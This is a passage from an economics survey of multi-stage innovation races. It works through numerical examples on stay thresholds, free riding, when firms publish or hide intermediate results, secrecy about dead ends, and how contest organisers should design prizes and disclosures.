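With a prize of $50 million, this comes to about 56%. A laggard that is 50% confident that its route works would leave, even though its position would be worth $4.1 million if it were sure.

The value of b depends on how closely the two routes are linked. The firm in the earlier example was 20% sure and had therefore stopped work. If there is a 50% chance that the two routes either both work or both fail, the rival's success raises the firm's belief to 60%, and it starts again. If the chance is 10%, the belief rises only to 28%, and the firm stays out.

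Even the firm at 60% stops again after two more periods of failure, when its belief in its own route falls below 56%. The firm learned from the leader's success that the problem had a solution, but each failure is further evidence that its own method won't work. A firm that starts at 80% would go on for up to eleven failed periods, and its position is worth about $1.6 million.

Such a laggard can also continue by switching to the leader's method, if it finds out through know-how spillover what that method was, or by looking for a third method. Neither is possible in Dosis and Muthoo's model, where a firm has one technology and chooses only how hard to work on it.

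### Fast problems, slow problems and the position of the milestone

If a problem is feasible, a higher chance p of solving it lowers the prize needed to keep a laggard in the race until p reaches about 0.545, and raises it after that. In Dosis and Muthoo's formulas, this stay threshold is the sum of the break-even prize in stage two, 2c/(p(2 − p)), which falls as p rises, and a catching-up term, 2c/(p(1 − p)), which falls until p reaches 0.5 and then rises. Dosis and Muthoo write that both the break-even prize and the stay threshold rise with p, but their formulas contradict this.

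With c at $1 million, the threshold is $32.7 million when p is 0.1 and $18.1 million when p is 0.2. It falls to a minimum of $10.6 million, then rises to $24.2 million when p is 0.9. A higher p helps the laggard by making both stages cheaper, but a very high p hurts the laggard because the leader will probably finish before the laggard can catch up.

That rise depends on dividing time into periods long enough for the leader to finish in one. When success can come at any moment, as in most of the models discussed so far, there is no such rise. Bimpikis and colleagues work in continuous time, and also let the stages differ in difficulty and the firms discount the future. Their stay threshold is the one from the 1983 race, with the same cost c per unit of time in both stages:

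(c/θ) × (1 + (r + 2θ)/μ).

Here μ and θ are again the hazard rates of the first and second stages, and r is the discount rate. With equal stages and no discounting, the threshold is 3c/θ, or $30 million if θ is 0.1 and c is $1 million. This is close to the $32.7 million found above, and the two models agree more closely as p gets smaller.

The threshold also depends on how far along the milestone is. Without discounting, it is c × (1/θ + 2/μ). The first stage's average length, 1/μ, counts twice and the second stage's, 1/θ, counts once, because the laggard must work through the first stage while the leader is trying to finish.

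If a project takes a lone firm ten years on average and costs $1 million a year, with two years of work before the milestone and eight after, the laggard stays in the race for any prize above $12 million. The threshold is $15 million if both stages take five years, and $18 million if eight years come before the milestone and two after. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the three thresholds rise to $13.6 million, $17.5 million and $19.6 million, because the laggard pays now for a prize that comes later.

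An early milestone is therefore the kind most likely to keep others in the race, because it costs the laggard less to match and the leader still has most of the work ahead. But it may be weak evidence that the later stages are feasible, and all these thresholds assume that they are.

### If the second stage might be impossible

In the models of Choi, Dosis and Muthoo, and Bimpikis and colleagues, everyone knows that stage two is feasible once someone has completed stage one. In practice, reaching a milestone seldom guarantees that the next stage is feasible. A compound that works in a dish may fail in people, and a prototype may be impossible to manufacture.

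In the $50 million race, suppose that after the leader's success both firms give stage two a 70% chance of being feasible. If the laggard caught up immediately, the two firms would work on stage two for at most eleven periods before giving up. Each firm's position would be worth about $9.2 million, compared with $19.7 million if stage two were certain to be feasible. The laggard needs a position worth roughly $11 million to justify catching up, so it quits, even though its rival has just proved that stage one can be done.

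By the time the laggard had caught up, its position would probably be worth even less, because every period in which the leader failed would make stage two look less promising. The laggard can also learn about stage two from the leader, but it sees only failures until the leader succeeds, and by then the prize is gone.

A rival's partial success therefore keeps the laggard in the race only if it removes enough doubt about the whole project, as a milestone that settles the hardest question will. A milestone that settles only an easy question may instead lead the laggard to quit, because it puts the rival ahead and gives little evidence about whether anyone will finish.

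### If there is something for the runner-up

The assumption that does most to strengthen the lost-prize effect is that the winner takes everything. Many markets have room for a second firm. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that the second firm to finish both stages also gets a prize, worth $20 million. (Dosis and Muthoo do not consider this case.)

A firm that has completed stage one when its rival wins can now carry on alone. It expects to spend $10 million finishing stage two, so its position is worth $10 million instead of nothing. A firm still in stage one when its rival wins would expect to spend $20 million on the two stages, so it would gain nothing by continuing.

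With a first prize of $50 million, adding the second prize raises the value of the laggard's position from $4.1 million to about $7.1 million. With a first prize of $30 million, the laggard quits if there is no second prize. If there is one, reaching stage two is worth about $15 million to the laggard, so it stays, and its position is worth about $2.4 million.

The second prize reduces what the laggard loses by being behind without changing what it learns from its rival's success, so a much weaker feasibility signal can be enough to make that success good news. The same would be true if the loser could sell a slightly different product or use what it had learned in its next project. A laggard has little chance to do either when the winner patents a single molecule.

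## Waiting for a rival to go first

Suppose firm B thinks a problem has a 50% chance of being feasible, and it sees that firm A is about to start work on it. If B waits and A succeeds, B will know the problem is feasible without having spent anything. If A fails for years, B will have avoided the same failures. A firm that expects to learn from its rival whether a problem is feasible therefore has a reason to do less work until then.

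Choi saw that this could turn a race into a waiting game. Each firm might prefer to let the others enter first, then enter itself if they did well. Or two firms might enter, and one might drop out after a long period without success, then return when the other completed the intermediate stage. Choi's model, in which quitting is final, leaves this possibility out.

Waiting is more attractive when a firm's position would be worth more after its rival succeeds. In the earlier $50 million race, where a stage takes a lone firm ten periods on average, the laggard's position was worth $4.1 million after the leader's success. A firm that is 50% sure of feasibility and sits out a period while its rival works has a 5% chance of seeing the rival succeed, so watching is worth about $0.2 million a period. If the two firms instead sell in different countries and each can win its own $50 million, the firm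 that waited expects to spend $20 million on the two stages after its rival's success and then collect $50 million. Its position is then worth $30 million, so watching is worth $1.5 million a period and costs nothing.

### Free riding when there is no prize to lose

Economists call this kind of waiting free riding. Keller and colleagues study it in a model without a race. Each player divides its resources between a safe option with a known income and a risky one, which pays off at random times if it is good and never if it is bad. The risky option is either good for all players or bad for all of them, and they see each other's choices and results. One player's success takes nothing from the others, and they all switch to the risky option and profit from it.

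Suppose the safe option earns $1 million a year. The risky option, if it is good, succeeds once every five years on average and earns an average of $2 million a year. Players discount the future at 10% a year. A player who cared only about this year's income would drop the risky option once they thought the chance that it was good had fallen below 50%. A lone player who plans ahead would keep trying until 25%, because a success would raise their income permanently. Five players acting as a team would keep trying until about 8%, because one success would help all five.

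Five players who each look after themselves also give up at 25%, exactly like the lone player. Write s for the safe income, g for the average income from a good risky option, and μ for the discount rate divided by the rate of success. A team of N players gives up at

μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

When the players act separately and all behave alike, they give up at the belief this formula gives for N = 1, however many of them there are. Starting from a 50% belief that the option is good, it takes 5.5 player-years of failure to reach the separate players' threshold of 25%, and 12 to reach the team's threshold of 8%. If the option is good, the separate players therefore miss it one time in three, and the team one time in eleven.

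In this example, each of the five players starts to hold back once the belief falls below about 48%. At 40%, each puts only 11.5% of its resources into the risky option. Their total effort is then 58% of what a lone player would put in at the same belief, so they learn more slowly than one player would.

Keller and colleagues explain why a player doesn't do extra work to encourage the others and then use their later results. Only a success would encourage the others, and a player who has had one already knows that the option is good. Players do better if they take turns. By swapping roles more and more often, they can get close to the right amount of experimentation, but never at the right speed.

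### What a winner-take-all prize changes

Waiting is much less attractive if the rival's success takes away the prize, and in a one-stage race that leaves nothing to wait for. This is why extra competitors tend to raise each firm's effort at a given belief about feasibility in Malueg and Tsutsui's race, while extra players reduce it in Keller and colleagues' model. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) cites work by David Besanko and Jianjun Wu, who found that players experiment too much when the free-riding model includes a penalty for being second.

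A two-stage race lies between these cases, because the rival's success in stage one informs the laggard while it can still win. But the laggard's chance of winning is usually poor, so firms have little incentive to wait. In the $50 million race, each firm waits for the other to do the work only when its belief is between 33%, where it quits, and about 35%.

### How a richer prize can mean less early work

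A firm can also hold back because it doesn't want to help its rival. Dosis and Muthoo found that this can happen when the prize gets bigger.

Before either firm has completed stage one, a firm's quitting belief is c/(pF), where F is the value of being the leader. A larger prize normally raises F and so lowers the quitting belief. But F drops suddenly when the prize passes the stay threshold, because the laggard then stays in the race. With a 0.1 chance of success (p) and a cost of $1 million (c) per period, the quitting belief jumps from 44% to 58% at that threshold.

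| Prize ($ million) | After a rival's success, the laggard | Quitting belief before any success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | quits | 50% |
| just under 32.7 | quits | 44% |
| just over 32.7 | stays | 58% |
| 35 | stays | 53% |
| 40 | stays | 44% |
| 50 | stays | 33% |

Two firms racing for $35 million therefore give up sooner than two firms racing for $30 million. Suppose both firms start out 75% sure of feasibility. With a prize just under the threshold, they work for up to seven periods, and if stage one is feasible, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them completes it. With a prize just over the threshold, they work for at most four periods, and the chance is 57%. Dosis and Muthoo point out that a recession that reduced the value of the product could increase research, because firms would no longer expect a rival to compete with them after a success.

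They attribute the early quitting to free riding, but free riding can't cause the jump. At the stay threshold the laggard only breaks even, so its position is worth nothing and it gains nothing by waiting for its rival to succeed. The jump comes from a change in the value of going first. The pioneer pays to discover that stage one is feasible, and the rival then uses that discovery to compete for the prize.

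The jump also depends on firms being able to return. In Dosis and Muthoo's race, a firm that has stopped working is still a threat, since it will come back as soon as its rival succeeds. If quitting were final, the last firm left in the $50 million race could expect to keep the whole prize, and it would work until its belief fell to 25% instead of 33%. Dosis and Muthoo assume restarting is free. Other economists assume it is prohibitively expensive, which seems closer to the truth when a firm has to dismiss a specialist team or sell its equipment. A firm that keeps a few researchers on the problem could probably return cheaply.

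### Learning from a rival's decision to stay or quit

So far the firms have had the same information about feasibility. If one knows more, the other can learn from its behavior before either has succeeded. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) shows that this can put the better-informed firm at a disadvantage.

In one model, an established firm and a startup with the same costs and skill compete in a one-stage race. Each firm makes a private forecast of whether the innovation is feasible, and the established firm's forecast is more reliable. Each firm can see when the other quits, and a firm that quits can't return.

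For example, suppose the innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible before either firm makes a forecast. The established firm's forecast is right 80% of the time, and the startup's is right two times in three. The prize is $100 million, the hazard rate is 0.2 a year if the innovation is feasible, and work costs $5 million a year, so a firm should quit when its belief that the innovation is feasible falls to 25%. A firm that knew both forecasts would put the chance of feasibility at 89% if both were optimistic, 67% if only the established firm's was, 33% if only the startup's was, and 11% if neither was.

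1. If the established firm's forecast is pessimistic, its belief is 20%, so it doesn't start. It could start anyway in order to find out what the startup thinks. But the startup would take its presence as a sign of optimism, and even a pessimistic startup would then keep working for four and a half years. After that much failure, the established firm would want to quit even if the startup turned out to be optimistic, so it would have paid for information it couldn't use.
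2. The startup enters whatever its own forecast, and sees immediately whether the established firm is working. If it isn't, a pessimistic startup leaves at once. An optimistic startup has a belief of 33%, so it works alone for up to two years.
3. If the established firm is working, the startup knows that its forecast was optimistic. A startup with a pessimistic forecast of its own now has a belief of 67% and stays for four and a half years.
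4. If the startup leaves at that point, the established firm learns that the startup was pessimistic and leaves too. If the startup stays, both firms know that both forecasts were optimistic, and they work for up to 7.9 years.

The firms have equal chances of winning unless only the startup is optimistic, in which case only the startup competes. Overall, the startup wins 20.6% of the time and the established firm 18.3%. If each worked alone, the established firm would succeed 36.7% of the time and the startup 33.3%.

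The startup has an advantage because it learns its rival's forecast at almost no loss to itself. The established firm has less use for the startup's unreliable forecast, so when its own forecast is pessimistic, it doesn't wait to learn the startup's. To check that this explains the startup's advantage, Awaya and Krishna also solved a version of the race with hidden exits, where neither firm could learn from the other. In that version, the better informed firm earned more.

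Each firm earns more when its own forecast improves, so the established firm would lose by replacing its experienced researchers with new PhDs. But it gains less from its knowledge than the startup does. If the two forecasts are nearly equally reliable, there can also be an equilibrium in which the startup reveals its forecast early instead. The startup is certain to have the advantage only when the gap in information is large, and in the example the advantage is small, about two percentage points.

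Awaya and Krishna suggest that this could explain why startups look overconfident. An outsider sees a startup pursuing a project that a better informed company has rejected. The startup knows about the rejection too, and has lowered its belief that the project is feasible from 67% to 33%, but this is still high enough to make the work worthwhile.

### When results arrive late

A clinical trial or a space mission may take years to give a result, so a firm deciding whether to invest doesn't know whether an earlier investor has succeeded. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies how this affects investment.

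In their model, investors arrive one after another and each has a single chance to invest. Everyone sees how much earlier investors spent, but each result appears only after a fixed delay. The first success to appear wins the whole prize and ends the race. An investor therefore has to consider both whether the technology works and whether an earlier investor whose result is still pending is about to win.

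Without a delay, investors spend as much as they can until their belief falls to a threshold, then stop for good. With a long delay, investment stops and starts. In one case that Klein and colleagues plot, investors start 40% sure that the technology works. If we take the delay to be a year, they invest fully for just under six months. So many results are then on the way that nobody invests for the rest of the year. When the early results show no success, there is less danger of being beaten, so investment resumes at 40% of the full rate. It falls to 32%, stops again, and resumes at 13% at the start of the third year. Investors who start 90% sure never pause. They invest fully for more than three and a half years, then cut back to about 58% and keep cutting.

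In this model, a lack of reported success from rivals suggests that the goal is less feasible, but also that there is less competition. Klein and colleagues give the example of Didier Queloz, who began a doctorate in 1992 on the search for planets around other stars. A decade of failed searches had lowered hopes of finding one but had also driven away competitors. Queloz and Michel Mayor found the first such planet in 1995.

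Investors in the model pause because they fear that someone has already won. Although this looks like free riding, they aren't waiting to learn from others, since an investor who passes up the chance to invest never gets another. Klein and colleagues compare these investors with a single funding agency that pays for all the work and receives the prize. Total investment is the same in both cases, but the investors make too much of it early, while the agency spreads it out to avoid paying for a second success.

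The stops and starts persist under some changes to the assumptions. If investors are unsure how long the delay is, investment still pauses when the delay is long enough, but only a limited number of times. If each extra unit of investment costs more than the last, investment never stops completely, though it can still rise and fall. If investors can choose when to invest, they invest in bursts separated by the length of the delay.

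### When effort is visible but results are private

In other cases a firm can see that its rival is working but not what the rival has found. A rival that keeps working may have succeeded, as Rosenberg and colleagues showed. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) shows that this uncertainty can eliminate free riding and may lead firms to experiment more than is optimal.

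Their two players take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one. As in Keller and colleagues' model, the risky option is good for both players or for neither, and one player's success takes nothing from the other. A player who succeeds chooses the risky option from then on. A player who has only failed may also choose it again, so that the other player suspects a success and keeps experimenting, producing results the first player can learn from.

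Suppose an attempt costs 1, a good option pays 20 one time in ten, and two players value a payoff one round later 5% less and start out 50% sure that the option is good. If results are public, the players make 11 failed attempts in total before they stop, just as a lone player would, although 15 would be best for them together. If results are private, they make at least 11 attempts in every equilibrium. Renault and colleagues prove tighter bounds for equilibria in which players don't randomize and treat a rival's return to the safe option as proof that the rival has failed. In this example, the players then make at least 14 attempts and fewer than 30. Such equilibria don't exist for all starting beliefs, and the upper limit doesn't cover equilibria in which players randomize.

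A player here has a reason to pretend to have succeeded, because it gains when the other keeps experimenting. In a winner-take-all race, a firm usually gains when its rival quits, so it has much less reason to encourage the rival. A firm that has succeeded may instead want to hide it.

### Too little work before a success, too much after it

It makes no difference to society which firm wins, but society can lose if firms give up on a feasible problem too early or repeat work that somebody has already done.

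The first loss occurs in Dosis and Muthoo's race when the prize is above the stay threshold. In the $50 million race, a planner maximizing total profit would continue until the belief fell to 25%, but the firms stop at 33%. (One proposition in the paper reverses this, but the formulas and the discussion both indicate that firms stop too early.) Below the stay threshold, the firms stop at the same belief as the planner, because the leader can expect to keep the whole prize.

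The second loss comes after one firm succeeds, when a laggard that stays in the race repeats the leader's work. Dosis and Muthoo also count it as waste when both firms work on stage one before either has succeeded, since the planner would fund only one firm at a time. This waste is small, because each firm's failures are as informative as the other's and the two succeed in the same period only 1% of the time. It counts as waste only because their model puts no value on speed, and they accept that an impatient planner might fund both firms.

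In Awaya and Krishna's model, delay is costly, and the planner wants both firms to work for as long as the innovation is worth pursuing. In the example, when only the startup is optimistic, it works alone for up to two years. The planner would have both firms work for one year, which gives the same chance of success sooner. If work were cheap enough for even a pessimistic established firm to start, two pessimistic firms would also waste some effort by staying longer than they should, because neither would yet know that the other was pessimistic.

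Das and Klein ask how much of the reward should go to the winner. In their model, two firms choose between an established method that is sure to work eventually and a new one that may be faster or may be useless. The first success ends the race, and the loser receives a share of the reward that depends on the patent's strength. If the firms are equally good at using the new method, they make the same choices as a cartel would, however strong the patent is.

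If one firm is better at using the new method, the weaker firm sticks with it longer than the cartel would want. With a strong patent, it does so even after the old method has become its better option. The weaker firm's failures make the stronger firm more pessimistic, so the stronger firm gives up the new method sooner and is less likely to win. With a weak patent, the weaker firm switches to the old method too early, because it would share in the stronger firm's success and doesn't want to discourage that firm. A breakthrough comes soonest, on average, with a patent of intermediate strength.

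## Publishing, hiding or shelving a success

A firm that has completed the first stage of a race may be able to choose whether its rival finds out. The better choice depends largely on whether the prize is above the stay threshold.

In a variant of the earlier races for $30 million and $50 million, the leader can hide its success, and its rival will give up after five more failed periods unless it hears of a success.

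With a prize of $30 million, an announcement makes the rival quit at once, and the leader's position is worth $20 million. If the leader keeps quiet, the position is worth only $16.8 million, because the rival may still catch up during those five periods. With a prize of $50 million, an announcement keeps the rival in the race until the end, and the leader's position is worth $30.4 million. Keeping quiet raises this to $33.7 million, because the rival may leave without learning that the stage can be done. If the rival is about to leave, silence is worth $9.6 million to the leader.

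An announcement can drive a rival out only if the rival believes it, and a firm without results has reason to make the same announcement. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill 2008) describes firms that demonstrate prototypes at trade shows or publish findings in commercial disclosure services. A patent application can serve the same purpose. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair 2025) models a leader that announces a pending application to influence a follower's research and product-market behavior.

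Choi suggested that uncertainty about the hazard rate could help explain shelving, in which a firm leaves a working innovation unused. A more familiar explanation is that the new product would take sales from the firm's old one. A firm may also shelve a partial result because selling or patenting it would show doubtful rivals that the problem can be solved. If the prize is above the stay threshold, those rivals will then compete to finish solving it. In the $50 million race, a leader whose rival was about to quit would sacrifice up to $9.6 million of early sales to avoid this. This reasoning applies only where a firm can hide its result, which it can't do in Choi's basic race.

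### Publish early, hide late, then quit

Song and Zhao let a firm choose whether to publish or hide its first-stage solution. As in Choi's race, nobody knows whether the first stage is feasible. A firm that publishes collects a reward, R₁, or splits it with the rival if the rival has also solved the stage. Publishing also gives the rival the solution, so both firms start work on the second stage, which pays R₂ to whoever finishes first. A firm that hides its solution works on the second stage alone, and it collects both rewards if it finishes before the rival solves the first stage. A firm can quit at any time but can't return, and its rival doesn't see it quit.

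In Song and Zhao's numerical example, converted here to dollars and years, the first stage pays $10 million and the second pays $2 million. The first stage costs $8 million a year and, if feasible, takes a year on average. Both firms initially think it is 80% likely to be feasible. The second stage costs nothing and takes two years on average.

In this case, a firm that keeps failing quits after about 15 weeks. Suppose a firm solves the first stage just before then. If it publishes, it gets $10 million and an even chance of the other $2 million, or $11 million on average. But its rival is about to quit, and publishing would keep the rival in the race. If the firm keeps quiet for a few more days, it can expect nearly the whole $12 million, so it hides its success.

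A firm that succeeds on the first day faces a rival that will keep trying for 15 weeks and can claim half of everything if it solves the stage in that time. Hiding the success until the rival quits is therefore worth about $10.6 million, less than the $11 million from publishing, so the firm publishes. The two choices are worth the same at about week five. Firms publish any success before then, hide any success between weeks five and 15, and quit at week 15 if they have none. Song and Zhao prove that this is the only equilibrium in which both firms behave alike.

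If H and θ are the hazard rates of the two stages, the period of hiding lasts

ln[H(R₁ + R₂) / (HR₁ − θR₂)] / (H + θ),

provided the firms stay in the race that long. Neither the cost of research nor the initial belief appears in this formula. If the cost fell to $2 million a year, the firms would stay for 80 weeks instead of 15 but would still hide successes only in the last ten. The rewards matter much more. A second stage worth $10 million would lengthen the period of hiding to 48 weeks, and if it were worth $20 million or more, firms would never publish. Hiding puts the first reward at risk, because the rival may solve the same stage, and in exchange offers a better chance at the second.

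In the first five weeks, a firm that hears nothing from its rival knows that the rival has failed so far. After that, the rival may have failed or may be hiding a success. By week 15, if the first stage is feasible, there is a 17% chance that the rival has already solved it. A firm that has failed until then puts feasibility at 73%, compared with 69% if firms published everything, but it is also more worried that it has lost.

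A late success therefore doesn't encourage the laggard, who may quit a problem that its rival has just solved. Song and Zhao say their result differs from Choi's because Choi's firms can't hide anything. Their 2021 version also covers unequal firms. In it, a firm with lower costs always has an information advantage, while better research ability can give a firm either an information advantage or a disadvantage.

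### When one firm is likelier to finish than two

In this example, two rival firms each give up after about 15 weeks, for a total of about 31 weeks of work. A firm with no rival would keep going for 36. If the first stage is feasible, the firm with no rival has a 50% chance of solving it, and the two rivals together have a 44% chance. These are also the chances of completing the whole project, since the second stage is always feasible and costs nothing.

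A firm that knew its rival was hiding a solution would be certain that the stage was feasible, but it could expect only half of the rewards. Working would earn it H(R₁ + R₂)/2, or $6 million a year, for a cost of $8 million, so it would quit. In this race, the possibility of a hidden success therefore gives firms a reason to quit, and this outweighs the encouragement of knowing that a rival that has announced nothing may still have succeeded. The firms quit while they are still 73% sure that the stage is feasible, whereas the single firm continues until it is only 67% sure.

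Song and Zhao show that a single firm is more likely to finish than two competing firms if H(R₁ + R₂)/2 is less than c, the cost of research per year, and less likely if it is more. The advantage of competition can be small, though. With a cost of $2 million a year, the chance of solving a feasible first stage is 95.4% with two firms and 95.0% with one.

Song and Zhao suggest that a defence ministry with a crucial but doubtful project should consider giving it to one firm privately instead of inviting several to compete. They measure success by whether anyone finishes, however long it takes. The two rivals do nearly as much work in 15 weeks as the single firm does in 36, so a ministry in a hurry might still prefer them.

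### Selling the solution instead of giving it away

A firm with a patent could charge its rival for the solution. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, ask whether the prospect of this income is enough to make firms publish. In their example, firms race to develop a vaccine. Each can use an established method or first do research to discover a faster one, as some companies did with messenger RNA. Everyone knows that both methods work, so a rival's discovery is not a signal of feasibility.

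Suppose the established method takes five years on average to produce a vaccine. The new one takes one year, but a firm needs two and a half years on average to discover it. Each firm spends $5 million a year, and the first vaccine earns $100 million. (The numbers are invented to fit Kim and Poggi's formulas.) With no news about its rival, a firm's best choice is to look for the new method. If it learns that its rival already has the new method, it should return to the old one, which gives it a 17% chance of winning, compared with 14% if it keeps searching.

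A leader that patents the new method reveals its success, which lets the rival make the better choice. The leader must therefore offer a licence that leaves the rival as well off as it would be with the old method. It can charge $35 million for the licence, which makes its total position worth $82.5 million. If it hides the discovery, the rival keeps searching for the same method and the leader's position is worth $81.4 million, so the leader patents.

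If the vaccine earns $200 million, hiding the method is worth $167.1 million to the leader and patenting it $165.8 million, so the leader hides it. Below a prize of about $145 million, the leader patents it instead. This is because the benefit of keeping a rival on the wrong course shrinks with the prize, while part of the licence fee comes from the research costs that the firms save by finishing sooner, and that part stays the same. The choice makes little difference to the leader but matters more to everyone else, because after the discovery the vaccine takes six months on average if both firms have the method and about ten if the leader hides it.

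These figures apply when the prior-use defence is strong. This defence lets a firm that made the same discovery independently keep using it after someone else patents it. If the defence is weak, a patent may also stop a rival that has secretly found the method from using it, which makes patenting more attractive. In this example, firms patent regardless of the size of the prize if the defence succeeds less than 75% of the time. When firms can see each other's discoveries, the first to find the new method always applies for a patent because it has no secret to protect.

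Kim and Poggi conclude that a bigger prize can slow innovation. They warn that limits on monopoly power and the rules on prior use affect whether firms share what they find.

### Why some firms publish and others don't

The predictions differ so much because economists have made different assumptions about what a firm gains and gives away when it publishes.

A firm may publish an early success because a partial result earns credit. In Song and Zhao's race, firms publish early successes only because the first stage has its own reward. Without that reward, a firm that published would give up its lead and get nothing in return. In Choi's race, the first stage earns nothing, so a firm would publish voluntarily only to scare off its rival. This works only below the stay threshold.

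Publishing also transfers the technology. Suppose a firm in Song and Zhao's example could prove it had solved the first stage without revealing how. The rival would then have to spend $8 million a year for a chance to compete for the remaining $2 million, so it would quit. The leader would publish at any date and collect the full $12 million. The leader in the example therefore hides its success because publishing would give the rival its know-how, not because it would show that the first stage is feasible. If the second stage paid more than $16 million, however, learning that the first stage is feasible would be enough to keep the rival working, and the leader would again have a reason to hide a late success.

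Hiding a success may also protect the leader much less if firms can see each other leave the race. Song and Zhao assume that they can't. If they could, a firm still at work after week 15 would reveal its success, because a firm without one would have quit. A rival that waited a moment to check would learn that the first stage was feasible, and would stay if research were cheap enough. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, lets firms hide even their final decision to launch or give up, so a company may fall behind without noticing, or carry on with a project that its rival has already found to be hopeless.

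The order reverses in a model by Catherine Bobtcheff and colleagues, which Song and Zhao cite. In that model, a solution becomes more valuable the longer its owner works on it, and researchers hide it at first, then publish it when it is mature.

### Hiding dead ends

Firms have less reason to publish failures than successes, because a failure earns no credit. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011) describes drug companies that screen 5,000 to 10,000 compounds for a new drug. About 250 go on to animal tests, and the companies record the others in databases that competitors can't see.

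In their model, two firms start a risky project that will turn out to be either valuable or a dead end. A valuable result becomes public through a patent, but a dead end stays private. A firm that reaches the dead end switches to a safer, less profitable project. If it told its rival, the rival would switch too and compete for the safe project. So the firm says nothing, and the rival keeps working towards the same dead end.

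The rival also becomes discouraged. A valuable result would have been public, so the longer the rival hears nothing, the more it suspects that the other firm has reached a dead end and moved on. It learns nothing from its own lack of results, because valuable results and dead ends take equally long to find. In Akcigit and Liu's example, based on figures from the drug industry, the weaker firm initially sees a 17% chance that the risky project is valuable. After three years of silence, its estimate falls to about 6%, and it moves to the safe project even if nobody has found anything wrong with the risky one. Secrecy about failure therefore makes firms stay too long with hopeless projects and can also make them abandon good ones.

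Akcigit and Liu simulated this race 500,000 times. The two firms spent an average of 14.9 years of combined work on risky projects for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared their results. Each drug cost $499 million instead of $382 million. Even if the safe project's reward exceeded its cost by only $1, the firms would keep their dead ends to themselves and lose 12% of the total profit they could have earned. This extreme result arises because a firm gains nothing by reporting a dead end, so the smallest loss is enough to keep it quiet. A very small payment could therefore be enough to get the firm to report it.

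Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to reveal dead ends. Both firms would deposit money with a mediator, and a firm that proved it had reached a dead end would receive a payment from its rival's deposit. The payment must be large enough that the firm reports at once instead of delaying or leaving the race and keeping the dead end secret. A private sale would be hard to arrange because a buyer who checks the information before paying already has it. Akcigit and Liu don't claim their exact scheme is practical, since the right payments depend on details a mediator would struggle to know.

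### What contest organisers should reveal

The organiser of a prize contest can decide what competitors learn about each other. Bimpikis and colleagues study a contest with two contestants and two stages, where only the first stage might be infeasible. The organiser can use both prizes and disclosures about progress to control how much one contestant's progress encourages or discourages the other.

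Suppose the organiser has $30 million to award and shows all progress on a public leaderboard. Each contestant spends $1 million a year, the first stage takes five years on average if it is feasible, and the second takes ten. By Bimpikis and colleagues' formulas, without discounting, a final prize of $10 million is just enough for a leader to finish, and $20 million is needed to keep a laggard in the contest. The organiser can spend the rest on an award for the first stage.

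| | Laggard stays | Laggard leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Award for the first stage | $10 million | $20 million |
| Final prize | $20 million | $10 million |
| Belief at which contestants give up on the first stage | 30% | 25% |
| Chance that someone completes it, if feasible, starting from a belief of 50% | 57% | 67% |
| Average time from then to the end | 6.7 years | 10 years |

Keeping the laggard in the contest shortens it but leaves less money to reward early attempts, so the contest is more likely to fail at the first stage.

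An empty leaderboard is discouraging too, since it shows that everybody has failed so far. The organiser could offer one grand prize and say nothing until somebody finishes. For the same expected budget, this makes the project more likely to be completed than a leaderboard that keeps laggards in the contest. But it takes longer, since one contestant may give up without knowing that the other has completed the first stage.

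A compromise is to keep progress secret until a fixed date and then announce it. Contestants don't see each other's early failures, and if one of them has succeeded, the other hears about it in time to carry on. Bimpikis and colleagues find that a well-chosen silent period always beats a leaderboard that keeps laggards competing. It also beats the single grand prize if the second stage takes very long and the contestants are doubtful enough at the start. An award for partial progress is a convenient way to announce a success, because contestants come forward to claim it. Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations and also gave awards for partial progress, with the first milestone at 1%.

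If everyone is sure that the goal is feasible, secrecy can discourage contestants, because the longer they go without news, the more they assume that somebody else is ahead. An announcement would confirm to the laggards that they are behind, without giving them any encouraging news about feasibility.

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) considers an organiser who needs only one success, so news of a rival's success can't encourage further useful work. The organiser could announce every success and give the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. The paper shows that changing only the announcements or only the division of the prize never improves on this, but changing both together can.

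They explain the reason with two contestants and two rounds. For illustration, suppose the prize is $100,000, an attempt costs $9,000, and the innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Both contestants try in the first round, and a contestant who fails must decide whether a second attempt is worthwhile.

If both contestants in a public contest have failed, the chance that the innovation is feasible falls to 20%. A second attempt would then bring in $7,500 on average, too little for either to try again. If the organiser hides the results but still gives the whole prize to the first to succeed, a contestant who has failed knows there is a one in six chance that the other has already won, so another attempt is worth only $6,250.

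Now suppose the organiser hides the results and splits the prize equally between everyone who succeeds by the end. If the other contestant has succeeded, the innovation must be feasible, and an attempt has an even chance of earning $50,000, so it is worth $25,000. If the other has failed, an attempt is worth $7,500, as before. There is a one in six chance that the other has succeeded, so an attempt is worth about $10,400 on average, and both contestants try again. If the innovation is feasible, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 75% to 94%.

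A rival's possible but unannounced success is good news here because the contestant can still share the prize. Hiding results and sharing the prize can produce an extra attempt only if λw/2 is greater than c, where λ is the chance of success when the innovation is feasible, w is the prize and c is the cost of an attempt. That is, half the prize must be worth an attempt to somebody who knows that the innovation is feasible and that the other contestant has already succeeded. The same comparison decided whether two firms were more likely to finish than one in Song and Zhao's race. The condition fails when the work is expensive relative to the prize. Contestants then leave while they are still fairly confident of feasibility, so they need little encouragement and the fear of having to share matters more.

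With more contestants and more time, intermediate designs are possible. Across a broad class of contests, Halac and colleagues find that the best design shares the prize equally and announces success once a set number of contestants have succeeded. If that number is one, the design is a public winner-take-all contest. Waiting until the end to make the announcement is better if the innovation is valuable enough. In a Columbia Business School article, Halac gave organisers a simpler rule, under which they start with a public winner-take-all contest and switch to hidden results and a shared prize on a date fixed in advance. The date should be earlier when success is less likely.

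## Evidence from past research races

To test for the feasibility signal, we would need a case in which a rival's success showed that a problem was solvable but did not reveal the method or the size of the market. We would also need to know how hard other competitors were working before and after the news, and some of them must have doubted beforehand that the problem was solvable. Past races rarely meet all these conditions, but a few well-documented ones meet some of them.

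### High-temperature superconductors, 1986–87
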